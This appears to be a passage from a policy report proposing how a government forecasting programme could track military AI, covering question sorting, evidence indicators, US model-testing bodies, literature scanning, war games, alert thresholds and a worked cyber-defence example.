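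Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas an analyst can now get a forecast from an AI while she is still writing. But she still needs a reason to include it. The officials in the 2022 study rarely complained that forecasts were slow or expensive, and cheaper forecasts would not have given the ICPM an office to run it.

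## Setting up a programme to track military AI

A central team that scores analysts' forecasts also has to decide what to forecast, what evidence to check the forecasts against, and when to warn someone. It could sort officials' questions, pair each forecast with direct evidence, and tie the results to a calendar and particular decisions. No government is publicly known to have combined these steps, so this procedure is a proposal that draws on programmes that each tried part of it.

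### Step 1: sort what officials want to know

Officials can answer some questions with a quick test, such as having an engineer check whether a published AI model can break into a test network. Questions about future events need forecasts. To find out facts that another government hides, such as how many working drone swarms China's army has, officials usually need spies, satellites or intercepted messages.

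| Topic | Measure now | Forecast | Leave to secret collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | How well captured or purchased drones steer after losing their radio link | Whether Chinese state media will name a swarm unit by the end of 2028 | How many working swarms Chinese units already have |
| Cyber attack | Which AI models can break into a test network without help | Whether a model that anyone can download will do so within a year | Which foreign agencies already use AI agents, and against whom |
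| Planning and targeting | Which AI tools American commands have bought | Whether another NATO army will buy a similar system by 2028 | Whether Chinese commanders rely on AI to choose targets |

A programme can easily mistake a hidden fact for something to forecast. A crowd of outsiders can estimate the probability that China has working swarms, but their estimate will mostly reflect what China has chosen to publish. Forecasters with security clearance can more usefully predict what intelligence collectors will find. If half of them put the probability of finding working swarms at 10 per cent and half at 80, a good satellite photograph would settle the disagreement. If they all say 5 per cent, the satellite is probably better used elsewhere.

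The team should redo the sorting every quarter. Until July 2026, whether an AI agent would break into a real company's systems was a question for forecasters. Engineers can now measure how often agents succeed, and forecasters can turn to whether armed forces will deliberately use such agents.

### Step 2: pair each forecast with direct evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on military AI, and each has its own delay and blind spots.

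| Evidence | What it is best for | Usual delay | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Capability | Days or weeks | Covers only models that testers can get, in conditions unlike war |
| Procurement records | Budgets and fielding | Months | A contract doesn't show that units work, and secret purchases are missing |
| Papers and patents | Early research | A year or more | Armies can stop their scientists publishing |
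| Battlefield reports | Use in combat | Days, though details take months | Both sides make propaganda, and software leaves few visible traces |

For each forecast, the team should name an indicator and write down beforehand how far a result would move the forecast. Suppose forecasters see a 20 per cent chance that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, will break into a standard test network within a year. Their indicator is whether a model that its developer keeps private does so. They judge this three times as likely if an open-weight model will succeed within the year as if none will. If a private model then breaks in, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. The factor of three is only a judgement, but settling it in advance makes the result harder to explain away.

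### Who tests AI models for the US government

The main civilian tester is CAISI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI. A simple way to measure it is to give two similar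 groups the same task and let only one use the model.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, has the leading role on hacking. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short.

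The programme may not be fully working yet. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), but did not name any company that had agreed. The White House had also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, the ones a foreign army can most easily obtain. Testers can still download those models, but they lose the 30 days' notice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not intend to publish the scheme's rules. Because the tests are also classified, a public forecasting platform couldn't use the NSA's results to settle questions and would need its own public test.

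Testing models for threats is separate from testing the AI that the armed forces use. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the second kind of testing too, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

Several of these offices have new names because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NSA (2026) refers to NIST's centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office. The change does not mark any technical milestone (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The Super Intelligence Office's website now names only its two top officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven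 Smart System. A forecasting team might therefore struggle to find out whom to warn at the office. Collins reports that the NSA is also setting up an AI mission centre, which should be fully running in January 2027.

The stated task of the White House's Super Intelligence Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and other groups (Brooks, 2026, *The Super Intelligence Force*). It does not test models. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its creation on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting, on 15 October. The Force adopted a charter that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned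 a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Force commissions assessments, and its announced role does not include forecasting what rival armies will do with AI, but it could still help. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, will build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks, and the number of those reports would be a good indicator. Clayton also heads the office that IARPA belongs to, so he could be the senior sponsor that earlier programmes lacked.

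The closest thing to a tracking mandate is a proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. It would create a cell in the Pentagon's AI office to monitor the military AI of China and other adversaries continuously, with classified reports at least once a year. A yearly report would be too slow for capability forecasts.

### How FUSE scanned papers and patents

IARPA tried to automate the search for new technologies with a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011) announced that FUSE would develop software to assess emerging technology continuously from published work. The contractors were BAE Systems, Raytheon, SRI International and Columbia University. According to GovLoop's *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball*, they planned to scan 30 years of technical, academic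 and trade literature in several languages. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012) reported that BAE's team alone included three universities and a patent-analysis firm.

The algorithms looked for patterns that changed over time. In a made-up example, the phrase "visual homing" appears in 3 papers one year, then in 8, 22 and 60. At first all the papers come from one laboratory, but by the fourth year they come from 15 laboratories in four countries, and companies have started to file patents. Software can score that combination of growth and spread without understanding the subject. *An indicator of technical emergence*, which grew out of the programme, describes a script that calculates several such scores for any topic a user chooses.

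FUSE's results are much less clear than its method, as there seems to be no public figure for how many of the topics it picked out became important, or how many important ones it missed. By 2020, IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* listed it under past research, alongside the technology forecasting market ForeST and a programme on forecasting cyber attacks. ForeST also used some of FUSE's approach, drawing on papers and patents. Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later co-wrote *Future Indices* for Foretell.

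Even a good scanner would produce mostly false leads, because few topics ever matter to an army. Suppose it checks 10,000 topics, of which 50 will turn out to be important. If it flags 80 per cent of the important ones and 5 per cent of the rest, it flags 40 important topics and about 498 others, so only about 7 per cent of its flags are right. That rate is far too low to justify a warning, but the scanner has cut the list from 10,000 topics to about 538, which question writers can read in a few days.

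People therefore have to check the output of automated analysis. *Securing America's Future*, by the US academic network NNCTA, applied machine learning to scientific papers and then had analysts, technologists and industry experts challenge the results. It found that China had the world's highest share of disruptive papers. It also reported that global production is poorly understood, which matters because a country that leads in papers may lack the factories to build the weapons.

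Scanners that look for growth in research can also miss work that has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A team tracking Chinese drone research should therefore flag subjects where publication suddenly falls as well as those where it grows.

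### What war games, scenarios and red teams add

A scanner finds only what people have written about, and a forecasting platform gives probabilities only for questions somebody has asked. War games are better at producing possibilities nobody has asked about, because the opposing players are trying to win.

In 2002 the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side in Millennium Challenge, a large US military war game. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then sank 16 simulated American warships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restarted the game. A forecasting platform would probably not have included a question about motorcycle couriers that year. But the game did not show how likely such a defeat was, because the result depended on one inventive general and on the organisers'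 rules for how many missiles got through.

War games miss things too. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later wrote that the navy's pre-war games had covered everything that happened in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

| Method | What it supplies | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A probability that the team can score later | Events that nobody thought to ask about |
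| Testing | What a system can do today | Whether an army will adopt it |
| War game | Moves by a thinking opponent | How likely those moves are |
| Scenario | A connected story of how several changes might combine | A reason to believe one story over another |
| Red team | The weak points of a plan or system | Whether a real enemy would find them |

These methods work best in sequence. After each war game, the staff list every move that surprised the other side and turn the plausible ones into forecasting questions. For example, a game in which the defenders rely on jamming would soon lead someone to ask the question about drone guidance that the public platforms missed. Forecasters would then estimate how likely that development is, and engineers would test how close current drones are to it.

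### Step 3: set dates, alert levels and a yearly review

Besides its monthly or quarterly review, each forecast should have an expiry date. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the programme should remove it from the reports that officials read, so that no one quotes a number that predates the latest models.

Each alert level should be tied to one decision and one official. As in the hedge example, the level equals the cost of acting divided by the damage that acting would prevent.

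Random variation can also set off alerts. Suppose the true chance of an event stays at 15 per cent all year, the alert level is 20 per cent, and the team averages ten runs of an AI forecaster every week. On difficult questions such averages vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so each week there is roughly a 2.4 per cent chance that the average will exceed the alert level by luck. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alert is about 70 per cent. If the team waits for two weekly readings in a row above the alert level, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that each week's errors are independent, which is optimistic, but the rule delays an alert by only a week.

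For the yearly review, a panel from outside the programme should list the year's 20 or so most important developments in military AI *before* it sees the programme's questions. The team can then count how many of these it had asked about, and how many of those it had already given a high probability six months ahead. It should also publish how many alerts were false alarms and how many decisions the programme changed. An outside body should agree to settle long-range questions if the programme closes, as RFI did.

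### One quarter's work on AI-enabled cyber attack

The forecasts, costs and readings in this example are illustrative. The quarter runs from January to March 2027. The decision is whether to require American civilian agencies, from April to June, to repair severe software flaws within three days instead of two weeks. The faster schedule would cost $30 million in overtime and interrupted services, and would prevent $200 million of damage if a major attack came. The alert level is therefore 30/200, or 15 per cent.

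The alert goes to Gold Eagle, a group that brings AI developers together with the Treasury, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA (ICT Business, *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group*). The group came out of the June executive order, which called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Developers of open-source models take part, according to Rozen and Acharya's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. CISA's director makes the decision, because CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The Pentagon would have to give the order for its own networks.

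| Indicator | Who supplies it | 4 January | 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed set of break-in tasks that the best open-weight model completes alone | NIST's centre | 20% | 45% |
| Severe flaws that AI has found and nobody has repaired | Gold Eagle | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Typical time from publication of a flaw to the first attack on it | Security companies | 9 days | 5 days |
| Incidents that AI companies have reported in the past quarter | The Super Intelligence Force's planned system | 2 | 5 |

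The second indicator counts only unrepaired flaws because finding more flaws can help defenders. Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 severe flaws in its first month of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders repair it.

The main question is whether, between 1 April and 30 June, an attack through a published flaw will put public services at five or more federal agencies out of action for over 24 hours. The answer will come from CISA's incident log. The question deliberately omits AI because faster repairs would help however the attackers found the flaw, and investigators may never learn whether software or a person did the work. Two supporting questions cover AI. The first is whether an open-weight model will complete half of the break-in tasks by 30 June. The second, on the classified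 platform, is whether the NSA will conclude by December that a foreign government has used AI agents for most of an attack.

| Week | What happens | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Staff update the indicators, settle last quarter's questions and post the new ones. AI systems and 40 people with clearance make forecasts | 9% |
| 7 | A new open-weight model more than doubles the score on the break-in tasks, which triggers an early review | 14% |
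| 9 | The number of unrepaired flaws jumps. The forecast crosses 15 per cent, and staff wait for another reading | 17% |
| 10 | The forecast stays above the line. Staff send Gold Eagle a one-page note with the forecast, the reasons and the costs | 18% |
| 11 | CISA's director decides, and records what she would have done without the note | 18% |
| 13 | Staff save every forecast, hold a short war game and draft next quarter's questions | 16% |

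At a probability of 18 per cent, the expected damage from waiting is 0.18 × $200 million, or $36 million, compared with $30 million for acting. The difference is only $6 million, so a director who doubted the cost figures could reasonably refuse to act. Three weeks' notice is enough to change a repair schedule but not to redesign a network.

Suppose she gives the order and by July no such attack has happened. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.03, which looks fine, but nobody can tell whether the order prevented an attack or there was never going to be one. A forecast of 60 per cent would have scored a worse 0.36, even though the warning may have worked. Staff could make the question conditional on CISA leaving the schedule alone and cancel it otherwise, but this would remove the most important cases from the record. It would be better to count attempted attacks on flaws that agencies had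 already repaired under the faster schedule. A large number would suggest that the order did some good.

### How such a programme fails

Asking questions that are too easy is the hardest failure to notice because it produces excellent scores. If a programme asks about 100 unlikely events and three happen, someone who answers 3 per cent every time gets a Brier score of 0.03, far better than the best method in ACE's comparison with the ICPM. If a simple rule like this scores nearly as well as the programme and no forecast ever crosses an alert level, the questions are probably too easy.

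Staff can spot stale forecasts by checking whether they change when the indicators do. If the score on the break-in tasks doubles and the related forecasts don't change for a month, forecasters have probably stopped paying attention. Staff can also report the share of forecasts past their expiry date, which a computer can calculate every night.

Rivals who hide their progress leave gaps in the evidence, such as papers that stop appearing or procurement notices that disappear from public websites, while those who exaggerate make announcements that nobody else can confirm. If Chinese state media have shown ten swarm systems and the Japanese and Taiwanese defence ministries have seen two in the air, forecasts should rely mainly on those two. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds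 of long-range ones by the early 1960s. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

That case also shows how warnings can feed an arms race even when the forecasts are accurate. Suppose Washington's forecast of a Chinese swarm force rises by 10 percentage points and the Pentagon buys more swarms in response. China sees the purchase and speeds up its own programme, which raises the true chance again. If each one-point rise in the forecast leads to a response that adds half a point to the true chance, the initial 10-point rise grows to 20. If the response adds 0.8 of a point, it grows to 50. The forecasters would be right at every stage, and their record would keep looking better.

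If forecasters' written reasons increasingly cite American purchases to explain a rising forecast of Chinese deployment, the programme is partly measuring the effect of its own warnings. Tying alerts to defensive measures lowers the risk that warnings prompt Chinese deployment, since China has little reason to respond to a faster repair schedule with more weapons. Before an alert leads to a purchase that could look like a threat, the team should ask forecasters how the rival would respond and include their answer with the alert.
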